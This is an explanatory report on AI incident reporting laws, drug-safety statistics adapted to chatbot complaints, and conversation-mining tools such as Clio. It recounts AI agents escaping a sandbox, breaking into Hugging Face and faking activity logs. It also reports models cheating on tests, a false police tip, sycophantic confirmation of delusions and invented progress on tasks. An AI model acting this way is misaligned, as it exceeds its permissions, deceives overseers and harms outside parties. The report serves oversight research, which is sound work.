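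At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process. Three federal agencies then published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices. The agencies were NIST, which sets technical standards, the NSA, which gathers intelligence, and CISA, which protects infrastructure from cyberattacks. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but companies that deploy such agents may use them too.

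In the agencies' terms, a *control incident* occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do, and this undermines its operator's limits or safeguards. An event can qualify even if it harms nobody outside the company. If an attacker has hijacked the agent with hidden text, the agencies don't treat its actions as uninstructed. A *control near miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Under the practices, companies should set severity scores in advance, preserve evidence, notify the government and affected parties, and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, the practices also call for analyzing the root cause and strengthening controls before the agent runs again.

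Reuters reported on 3 December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The commitments come from a voluntary accord the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before the standards exist.

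| Rules | Binding? | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Yes | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | No, but signatories use it to comply with Article 55 | Published July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | From January 2027 |
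| White House demand | Officials call it mandatory but cite no statute or penalty | October 2026 |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | No | October 2026 |
| Audit commitments | No | Auditors due by 31 December 2026 |

The voluntary practices could still become legally binding in California. SB 53 allows the emergency office to accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. A developer that chose to follow the federal document would then violate state law if it failed to meet those standards.

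### The break-in at Hugging Face

The first serious test of these rules came in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating how well its agents could hack when some of them escaped their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for information about the evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI said its agents were responsible.

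California's emergency office had no complaint about OpenAI's reporting. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". The break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the category for deceptive models could apply.

Arnold and Llerena examined that category soon after the attack and found each part open to dispute. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to elicit hacking within a sandbox, not an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest part to prove was that the break-in demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", since almost any improvement in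 a model's abilities raises that risk a little.

Some of the missing evidence came in late August, when outside investigators reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This strengthens the case for deception. The state's ruling could still be right, because the question of catastrophic risk remains unresolved. But Snow gave his view before these findings came out, and a company facing a 15-day deadline would usually have to decide with even less information. Arnold and Llerena object that before developers report an incident, the law requires them to know things that an investigation would have to establish.

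The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, needed OpenAI's permission. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. A public investigator with legal powers would not have had to accept these terms.

In the EU, OpenAI did notify the authorities. The code of practice lists cyberattacks as a type of serious incident, whether or not anyone is hurt, so the break-in fits its wording much more easily than it fits California's. The European rules were better at producing a report, but they did not guarantee an outside investigation, and the Commission could not issue fines until August.

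After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes an earlier bill of his would have covered the attack. That bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have required annual outside audits. In November 2026 the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. As state officials interpret the law, OpenAI was never required to report the attack.

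Anthropic and Meta disclosed other incidents in which their agents had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 covered none of these incidents. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, the companies attacked and government evaluators.

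### Harms below the thresholds

Legislators chose most of these triggers by imagining the worst that AI might do. Requiring reports of deaths and billion-dollar losses is easy to justify, but the authorities would probably hear about them anyway. The warning signs of an unfamiliar harm are more likely to be small and odd.

OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025, for example, would not have been reportable under California's definition. It wouldn't have been a control incident under the federal practices either, since no agent broke through a safeguard. The EU code covers serious harm to mental health, but OpenAI would have had to learn that a user was seriously harmed and that its model played a part, which is hard to establish in a single case.

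Near misses can give earlier warning than accidents. Hoefer argues that they can show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows what failed once. If agents often test a sandbox for weaknesses before one escapes, reports of the failed attempts might lead someone to strengthen the sandbox in time. None of the binding laws requires an event to be reported merely because it was a near miss.

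The deadlines also don't limit how long a company takes to detect an incident. In July 2026, another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Police complained of a delay of about two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic knew. Even if California's law had covered the false tip, its 15-day deadline would have run only from discovery. A law meant to shorten this kind of delay would have to require better monitoring as well as faster reports.

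Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report whatever is most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This would cover unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in dangerous fields such as biology, and failures of safety or security, even if no harm followed. Reporting a type of event would matter less once people understood it well, so regulators would need the power to revise the list.

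A law can define "unexpected" effects, as drug regulators have done for decades. In the United States, a drug company has 15 days to report a side effect that is serious and unexpected, meaning that the drug's current label doesn't list it. An AI law could require developers to file a list of anticipated effects before release, then report any serious effect not on the list. A company might list every harm it could think of to avoid reporting any, so someone would have to reject entries as broad as "may cause distress". Limiting reports to serious effects would also exclude those that are only a nuisance at first.

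### What GovAI recommends

GovAI proposes seven changes to the American state laws and the EU rules, most of which would have made a difference to the Hugging Face case:

1. Make developers report near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were part of an internal test, and one of the two models behind them was unreleased.
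3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, so that companies can't set the limits.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it. KQED, a public broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve. Without logs, an investigator may have to rely on an agent's own account of what it did.
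6. Try out *safe harbours*, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix a failure, check that they have done so, and share the lessons across the industry.

Extending reporting to near misses and to models in internal use would probably help most in discovering new effects, because it would bring in events that regulators seldom hear about. The proposals for investigation, preservation and repair would help people learn more from each event. But nearly all seven proposals depend on a distinct event that somebody can report and investigate, so they would do little to reveal a gradual loss of skill or a slight bias spread over thousands of decisions.

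### Objections to wider reporting

A common objection is that reporting is a burden, because an engineer who is writing a report during an emergency isn't fixing the problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company could send a simple notice at first and a full account afterwards, and could report less urgent events at regular intervals. They argue that a broad duty to report is reasonable if each report is short. Regulators also need staff who can read and understand the reports, and a state emergency office may not have many.

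Companies also worry that a detailed report will expose trade secrets or teach attackers how to repeat a failure. California addresses much of this concern by exempting reports from public records law, but secrecy also keeps the information from other developers who may have the same weakness. Arnold and Llerena accept the need for confidentiality but want governments to share reports with officials who can act on them, and to warn vulnerable companies. They note that the EU's AI Act allows such sharing with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. A regulator could also publish a description of the failure without naming the company or explaining how to reproduce it.

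Legal exposure is harder to deal with. Hoefer notes that a candid report may set out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. California's lawsuit gives companies a concrete reason to fear this. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, the policy institute IAPS proposed protecting developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. If the protection is too broad, a company could escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it. A narrower version would keep the report out of court but leave the underlying logs and emails available as evidence. GovAI's call for a pilot seems sensible, since nobody yet knows how much protection AI companies would need before they reported candidly.

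A government could also follow Wei and Heim's advice to keep efforts to learn from incidents separate from punishment. It could run a confidential reporting scheme for near misses and a compulsory one for serious harm, each with its own staff and rules on how officials may use the reports.

Reporting duties could also produce too many reports. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, so a broad definition of a near miss could cover much ordinary testing. If a developer runs a million agent tasks a month and an agent tries to get around a restriction in 1% of them, reporting each attempt separately would produce 10,000 reports a month, and an important one might go unread.

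Developers could instead send monthly counts of familiar attempts and individually describe only those that were severe or of a new kind. Aviation shows that a reporting system can collect large numbers of mostly minor events. One study cited by Wei and Heim estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7% from other sources.

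## Finding signals in collections of harm reports

A regulator that receives thousands of reports still has to work out which point to something new. Drug safety agencies have dealt with this problem for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the World Health Organization each keep a database of suspected side effects reported by doctors, patients and drug companies. The agencies can count the people who reported a rash after taking a drug, but they seldom know how many people took it, so they can't calculate how often it causes a rash. As Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026) explain in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, the databases also lack a comparison group of people who took no drug. Analysts therefore compare the reports on one drug with those on all the others.

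### The proportional reporting ratio

Suppose an agency collects complaints about chatbots. Some of them mention that the user stopped taking prescribed medicine after a conversation. The numbers here are invented:

| | Mention the harm | Don't mention it | All reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot A | a = 30 | b = 170 | 200 |
| Other chatbots | c = 60 | d = 2,940 | 3,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) is the share of Chatbot A's reports that mention the harm, divided by the same share for the other chatbots:

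PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)] = (30/200) / (60/3,000) = 15% / 2% = 7.5

The ratio would also be high if Chatbot A's users had unusually few other complaints, so it doesn't mean that they are 7.5 times as likely to stop their medicine.

To allow for chance, analysts calculate a 95% interval on the logarithmic scale. The standard error of ln(PRR) is

√[1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d)] = √[1/30 − 1/200 + 1/60 − 1/3,000] ≈ 0.21

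Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 0.41, and e^0.41 is about 1.5. Dividing and multiplying 7.5 by this factor gives an interval of roughly 5 to 11.

*Neurological adverse events of ROS1 inhibitors for non-small cell lung cancer*, a study of reports on a group of cancer drugs, uses the customary thresholds for a signal, which are a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what we would expect if the product and the harm were unrelated, and a value of 4 corresponds to a significance level of about 5%. Analysts usually also want at least three reports. Chatbot A easily meets these thresholds, with a chi-squared of about 116.

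The *reporting odds ratio* is similar to the PRR. It compares reports that mention the harm with reports that don't, using the formula (a/b) / (c/d), which gives about 8.6 here. It counts as a signal if the lower end of its interval is above 1 and there are at least three reports. According to *Neurological Adverse Events Associated with the Use of Janus Kinase Inhibitors*, it corrects for a bias that affects the PRR when there are few reports.

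### When there are only a few reports

Neither ratio is reliable when it is based on only one or two reports. Suppose analysts calculate from the totals in a table that they should expect 0.02 reports of some harm for a product, and they receive one. That single report is 50 times the expected number.

Bayesian methods deal with this by *shrinkage*, which pulls a ratio towards 1 when there is little evidence. A simple version adds half a report to both the observed and the expected numbers. The single report then gives 1.5/0.52, or 2.9 instead of 50. For Chatbot A, the expected number is 200 × 90/3,200, or about 5.6, because 90 of all 3,200 reports mention the harm. Shrinkage lowers its ratio of observed to expected only from 5.3 to 5.0. The base-2 logarithm of the shrunken ratio is called the *information component*, and analysts treat a product as having a signal if the lower end of the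 component's 95% interval is above zero. *PDL1 inhibitors may be associated with a lower risk of allograft rejection*, another drug study, prefers this measure because it produces fewer false signals. However, a new harm may need more reports before anyone investigates it.

Analysts can also borrow evidence from related harms. *Semantic Similarity-Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (2025) uses reports on medical terms with similar meanings to inform the estimate for a rare term. The method could suit chatbot complaints, where one family may write "paranoid" and another "delusional" to describe much the same problem.

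Tan and colleagues object to sorting everything into signals and non-signals. Two drugs might each have an estimated ratio of 1.5, one with an interval of 1.05 to 4.95 and the other with an interval of 1.45 to 1.65. Both would pass a test of whether the ratio exceeds 1, but investigators know far more about the size of the second effect. A drug database contains thousands of products and reactions, so analysts also have to correct for the number of comparisons.

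There is good evidence that the method helps. EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) applied a PRR screen to old reports to see whether it would have revealed known safety problems sooner. It would have in about 54% of cases, according to PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring*. In the rest, ordinary methods such as reading case reports were at least as quick. The EMA recommends using both.

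### Under-reporting, publicity and duplicates

Most side effects never reach these databases. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached the official system. In the median study, 94% had not, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

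The share of cases reported varies widely from one harm to another. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a more recent review, describes a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction reached the national scheme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Part of the reason cases go unreported lies with the people who are meant to report them. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had found a strong link between under-reporting and health professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

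Doctors may be more likely to report a drug reaction if it is not yet on the drug's label. According to Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, one study estimated that family doctors reported 30% to 50% of serious reactions of this kind. That is well above the usual reporting rate, though the studies differ too much for a close comparison. If users of AI systems behave similarly, unanticipated harms may be more likely to be reported than familiar ones.

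Under-reporting doesn't distort the PRR if it affects all kinds of report equally. If people had reported only half as many of Chatbot A's problems, the agency would have 15 mentions of the harm in 100 reports. The ratio would still be 7.5, with a wider interval of about 4 to 13. The ratio is distorted when people report one harm from one product more readily than other problems.

Publicity often inflates the ratio. Suppose newspaper coverage of a case involving Chatbot A triples the number of people who report the harm, to 30. Without the coverage, the agency would have had 10 mentions in 180 reports, and a ratio of 2.8. Duplicate reports also inflate the ratio. If the 30 reports described ten events three times each, the correct ratio would again be 2.8.

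Both problems are common in records of AI harm. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI agents, describes how public interest in AI brings more reports to the AI Incident Database, while journalists may lose interest in individual failures as the technology becomes routine. The paper suggests that the loss of coverage has the larger effect.

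Candid companies can also look worse than secretive ones. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of failures by AI agents, warns that companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible in its records. One independent research site supplied the most entries, so what interests its researchers also affects the totals.

### How one complaint hides another

Suppose the company behind Chatbot A raises its price and receives 800 complaints about billing. The medical harm now appears in 30 of 1,000 reports, or 3%, and the PRR falls from 7.5 to 1.5. Drug safety specialists use the term *masking* for this effect, in which the PRR drops below the usual threshold although just as many people have come to harm.

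Masking can also come from the comparison group. If a competitor receives 500 reports of the same harm, the share among the other chatbots rises to 560 of 3,500, or 16%. Chatbot A's ratio drops to 0.94, so it looks slightly better than average. Analysts can remove the dominant complaint or product and recalculate the ratio, but only if they notice that it is dominant.

### Looking through records instead of waiting for reports

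In *active surveillance*, investigators search for harm in records kept for other purposes. The FDA does this through its Sentinel system, which relies mainly on health insurance claims. Insurers and healthcare organisations keep their own data in a shared format. The FDA sends them a program, they run it on their records, and they return summary results instead of patients' files.

The claims show who received a drug, so investigators can calculate a rate. Suppose 400 of the 500,000 people who start one drug are hospitalized with bleeding, compared with 200 of the 500,000 who start a similar drug. The rates are 8 and 4 per 10,000, and they don't depend on doctors remembering to file reports. But doctors may have given the first drug to sicker patients, so investigators still have to adjust for differences between the groups. Claims also miss harms that people don't seek treatment for.

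A similar system for chatbots would need records of who uses them, which insurance claims don't include. The Danish and American hospital researchers therefore had to search patients' notes for words such as "ChatGPT". A better system might link chatbot accounts to health records with users' consent, but the people who agreed might differ from those who refused. The necessary records are easier to get for AI medical devices, provided that hospitals note which device and software version they used for each patient.

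### What reports on AI medical devices contain

AI medical devices in the United States already have an official reporting system. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and manufacturers must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE.

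In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic, Cohen and colleagues examined 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023, drawn from a sample of 823 AI devices. About 91% described malfunctions. Only two described deaths, and both of those reports indicated that the device was not to blame. In another case, a heart scan analysis missed a problem and the patient later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer reported an injury, then traced the error to a human analyst.

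Two products, a machine for identifying microbes and a blood glucose meter, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports, or 63%. (The paper states that fewer than five devices account for over 98%, but the four largest product categories in its table add up to 82%.) Most reports on the microbe machine concerned wrong identifications, and the main complaint about the meter was wrong readings. This could easily cause masking, because if another diagnostic device often gave wrong results, its reports would look normal beside these.

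The number of reports is a poor guide to danger. The glucose meter had 275, many of which described mistakes by users, such as testing with expired strips. A system for monitoring hospital patients had only two, but both described emergency alerts that failed to reach the right staff. Babic and colleagues add that a manufacturer may have many reports because it is conscientious about filing them. Nobody can turn the counts into rates, because MAUDE doesn't record how often each device is used.

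Much of the basic information is also missing. None of the 943 reports included the location of the event, and 32% had no date, compared with about 22% of reports on medical devices in general. Without locations, analysts can't check whether a tool fails mainly in hospitals whose patients differ from those in its training data. Missing dates make it hard to connect a failure with a software update.

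Some problems don't fit the form at all. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, when only 30 have it. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, since about one in five patients with an 80% chance of disease would be healthy. The fault appears only when somebody compares the predictions with the diagnoses for the whole group. Doctors may also ignore a useless tool without reporting it. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA quarterly updates on changes to a device's training data and the settings where doctors use it, along with checks of its performance.

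Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, added safety notices from 18 European countries to MAUDE reports. They found 686 relevant notices, or 179 after removing duplicates. Of 903 AI devices, 826 had no MAUDE report and no European notice. Manufacturers had recalled 27% of the devices with a report or notice and 2.7% of those without. So the reports and notices are informative, but 22 of the 43 recalled devices had neither.

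It is less clear how much warning the reports gave. Ren and colleagues counted reports and notices up to August 2024, apparently including any that followed a recall, and a notice may simply announce the fault that led to the recall. They also used a form of Bayesian shrinkage to find which kinds of problem were associated with recalls. Problems with how people used a device were associated with roughly three times the recall rate, but the 95% interval ran from 0.97 to 10.7 times. Any count is also hard to interpret because another FDA programme allowed makers of 552 of the devices to submit some malfunctions as grouped summaries, so one report might represent many failures.

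### A navigation system before and after AI

The Reuters investigation *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. Only 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The rest might concern hardware faults, such as a broken cable or a loose screw, or software faults that whoever filed the report didn't recognise.

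One example is TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about TruDi in roughly its first three years. The manufacturer added AI in 2021, and the FDA received at least 100 reports over the next four years, an increase from about three a year to about 25. These reports describe at least ten injuries, including two strokes. TruDi's current owner said there was no credible evidence causally linking the injuries to the system or its AI.

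The increase in reports is a signal, but the reports don't establish what caused the injuries, and more operations or greater willingness to report could explain part of it. The share of reports about misplaced instruments can be compared before and after the change without knowing the number of operations, but with only eight earlier reports, a single one would shift the earlier share by 12.5 percentage points. The FDA could learn more by obtaining the number of operations with each version and the system's logs from the operations that went wrong.

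The FDA may not have enough staff for such work. Reuters reported that about 15 of 40 AI scientists in one important FDA unit had left or lost their jobs in early 2025, though the government said the agency was still recruiting. Few manufacturers seem ready to do the work themselves. Dolin and colleagues noted that only 9% of registered AI tools had a surveillance plan.

### Applying the ratios to chatbots

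Unlike a drug, whose ingredients stay the same from year to year, a chatbot can change overnight. Suppose 3,000 reports on one chatbot arrive evenly over a year, and 2% normally mention a certain harm. A faulty update that lasts four days, as OpenAI's flattering one did, would account for about 33 reports. Even if 15% of those mention the harm, the share for the whole year rises only to 2.1%. If the agency sorted the reports by version, it would see five mentions in the faulty version's 33 reports, about 7.5 times the normal share. But most existing forms record only the model's name. Medical AI also changes. *From model failure to system harm* cites a study in which 44.9% of FDA-approved radiology AI devices had received software updates.

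People also use chatbots for many purposes, and each attracts different complaints. Suppose 10% of reports about companionship mention self-harm, compared with 1% of reports about programming, whichever chatbot people use. If 80% of one chatbot's reports concern companionship and the rest concern programming, 8.2% of its reports will mention self-harm. If only 10% of its competitors' reports concern companionship, 1.9% of theirs will. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a PRR of 4.3, although the chatbot is no worse than its competitors at either task. Analysts can avoid this error by calculating a separate ratio for each use, but they need to know what each person was using the chatbot for, and each ratio is based on fewer reports.

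In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health*, Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google, doubt that user complaints and reports of serious events will be enough to monitor general-purpose models in healthcare. An older medical AI might only look for lung cancer on scans, whereas a general-purpose model may have thousands of tasks.

The hardest problem is that the comparison products may share the fault. If every chatbot flatters its users, and this harms them equally, each one will have a PRR of about 1. Analysts could compare chatbots with something else, such as search engines, or with reports from before the fault appeared. They should also sort the reports by underlying model, because a companion app and a shop's customer-service bot may run on the same one. The main records often omit the underlying model. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a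 study of 1,901 AI incidents, linked each incident in its main analysis to the system's provider and deployer but not to the supplier of the model inside it.

No published study appears to have calculated these reporting ratios for AI incidents. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) proposes a framework with a similar aim, identifying systemic harms from individual reports. A large collection of complaints that recorded the product, version, date and use would suit a first attempt much better than the existing news-based incident databases.

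Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the missing number of users instead. They used OpenAI's figures and public data on chatbot use to calculate that US conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot responded harmfully in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Harmful conversations increased by about two thirds, but their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%. After allowing roughly for uncertainty, they estimated a 58.6% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 9.8% probability that harm per conversation had risen without any fall in use. The remaining cases were too close to classify.

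The fall is less informative than it looks. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the total by an assumed share of bad answers. Dividing that number by the total cancels any error in the total, but leaves only the assumed share. They derived this share from OpenAI's figures for successive ChatGPT models and applied it to every chatbot. If a companion app had become more dangerous over the same period, this calculation would not have shown it.

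## Searching real conversations for problems nobody had listed

Reporting ratios are useful only once people have filed reports. A company that runs a chatbot can also search its conversations, including those of users who never complained. Nobody can read millions of conversations a day, so companies have language models read a sample, sort it into groups and describe each group to the staff. The company doesn't need to list possible harms first, though the results depend heavily on what it asks the models to describe.

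### From conversations to named groups

Several AI companies have built systems of this kind. The best documented is Clio, which Anthropic uses to study conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Clio*:

1. Analysts draw a sample of conversations, either at random or on one subject, such as elections.
2. A language model answers a question about each conversation, for example what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
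3. Another model converts each answer into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers in which answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into groups. It assigns each answer to the nearest group centre, recalculates the centres and repeats until little changes.
4. The software discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
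5. A model reads a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
6. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary could identify a person or a small organisation.
7. The software arranges the groups under broader headings, and staff browse them on a map. They can colour the groups by size, growth or the share of requests that Claude refused, and look more closely at any they didn't expect.

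Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent each. To test its accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio works for common topics, but the test didn't measure whether a small, strange group of conversations would stand out.

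The question in the second step limits what the search can find. If the model is asked to describe the user's task, flattery about a business plan ends up in a group about business and flattery about a poem in one about poetry. A group for flattery will appear only if somebody asks how Claude responded to the user's ideas.

Rare problems can disappear in the fourth step. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a study of the system's privacy, gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. A problem that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would produce 50 cases only in a sample of about five million, and k-means would still have to put them all in the same group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

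### What Clio has found

Some patterns appeared only across many conversations. Clio grouped requests from many different accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were being used together to produce spam, and removed them.

Clio also exposed side effects of Anthropic's own safety filters, which flag harmful conversations. For each group of conversations, the researchers compared how often the filters flagged it with how concerning a language model judged it to be. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the filters had wrongly flagged discussions of the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information. They had also missed many translations of sexually explicit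 text.

Anthropic used Clio to look for unknown risks when it first let Claude operate a computer, in October 2024, and before that year's US elections. Most of the election activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules already banned, and Tamkin and colleagues don't name any new harm from computer use. In safety searches like these, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a group back to its accounts.

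The company has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and uses it for more routine measurement. According to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), one early project tracked the use of Claude at work, starting with about a million conversations over seven days. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) used 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% broke the company's election rules. Even if all 250,000 conversations were American, 0.002% would be only five, so the true rate could easily be half or double the reported figure.

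### Users who hand over their judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Clio to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for cases where people might give up their own judgement. They call this "disempowerment" and divide it into three forms.

| What the user may give up | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
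| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An accurate view of reality | Claude confirms a belief that the government is plotting against the user | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Their own moral judgements | The user trusts only Claude to decide what is right | 0.01% to 0.076% | None found |
| Their own decisions and actions | The user has Claude make many of their personal decisions | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

A small model first screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each form and described what the user and Claude had done. The researchers then grouped these descriptions, which covered behaviour as well as subject matter, so conversations about quite different subjects could fall into the same group.

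The groups showed how the harm came about, which the definitions had not specified. Claude seldom made things up. Much more often, users said they were being followed or had a divine mission, Claude agreed with words such as "CONFIRMED", and the users then built on the belief. A tester worried about false beliefs might have looked mainly for invented facts and missed this. In other groups, people asked for complete romantic messages, sent them as written and regretted it, and some told Claude "It wasn't me" afterwards.

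The researchers had asked the rating model to find users who treated Claude as a master, but it also flagged a group of users who made Claude call *them* "Master". A simple count would have hidden this mistake.

The rates are less reliable than the descriptions. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe". The screening step also missed a little over 10% of the relevant conversations. Like OpenAI's figures for distress among ChatGPT users, the rates don't show how the same people would have fared without a chatbot.

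Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the rise was gradual, and different people may have started giving ratings. For instance, as models make fewer basic mistakes, users have less reason to rate an ordinary coding session, so personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated.

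### Starting from a worsening mood

In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026), a researcher at OpenAI, describes a way to search ChatGPT conversations for problems without first choosing a topic or defining harm. The method relies on the idea that people react when a chatbot lets them down, even if they don't complain or realise what went wrong. A language model reads past conversations and picks out those in which the user's mood worsens. It then checks whether ChatGPT did anything that might have caused the change, and explains any fault with quotations as evidence. Finally, models group the explanations to find common themes.

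Sheahan gives several examples of what this turned up:

- A user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT described a different earthquake, using out-of-date sources, and stood by its answer when the user objected.
- ChatGPT promised to work on a task in the background and gave delivery times. After the user had waited for hours, it admitted that it couldn't do the work.
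- A user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, without making clear whether whole rows should go. ChatGPT assumed that they should, and the user lost data.
- ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by asking whether the user wanted the next step, when it could simply have done it.

The repeated offers are the best example of a problem that ordinary tests would miss, because each one looks polite by itself. Most of the other faults broke rules that OpenAI had already written in its Model Spec, its guidelines for how its models should behave. Inventing progress on a task, for instance, is dishonest. For these faults, the search was useful because it found the situations in which ChatGPT broke the rules.

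Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec. Sheahan doesn't give the underlying rates, but a search limited to these conversations could still miss most violations. Suppose mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and that 2% of these contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. Reviewers who read only the conversations where mood worsened would find about twice as many violations per hour as they would in the rest. But in 100,000 conversations, they would cover 200 violations and miss 900, more than four fifths of the total.

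There is some evidence that the method picks up real differences. Without being told what to look for, the judging models noticed that GPT-5 was less warm than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements. ChatGPT's users had already complained about GPT-5's tone, so this was a check on the method rather than a discovery. In a separate test with human labels, GPT-5 was a better judge than OpenAI's older o3 model, and o3 was better than the even older o1. Sheahan concludes that models had only recently become capable enough for this kind of search.

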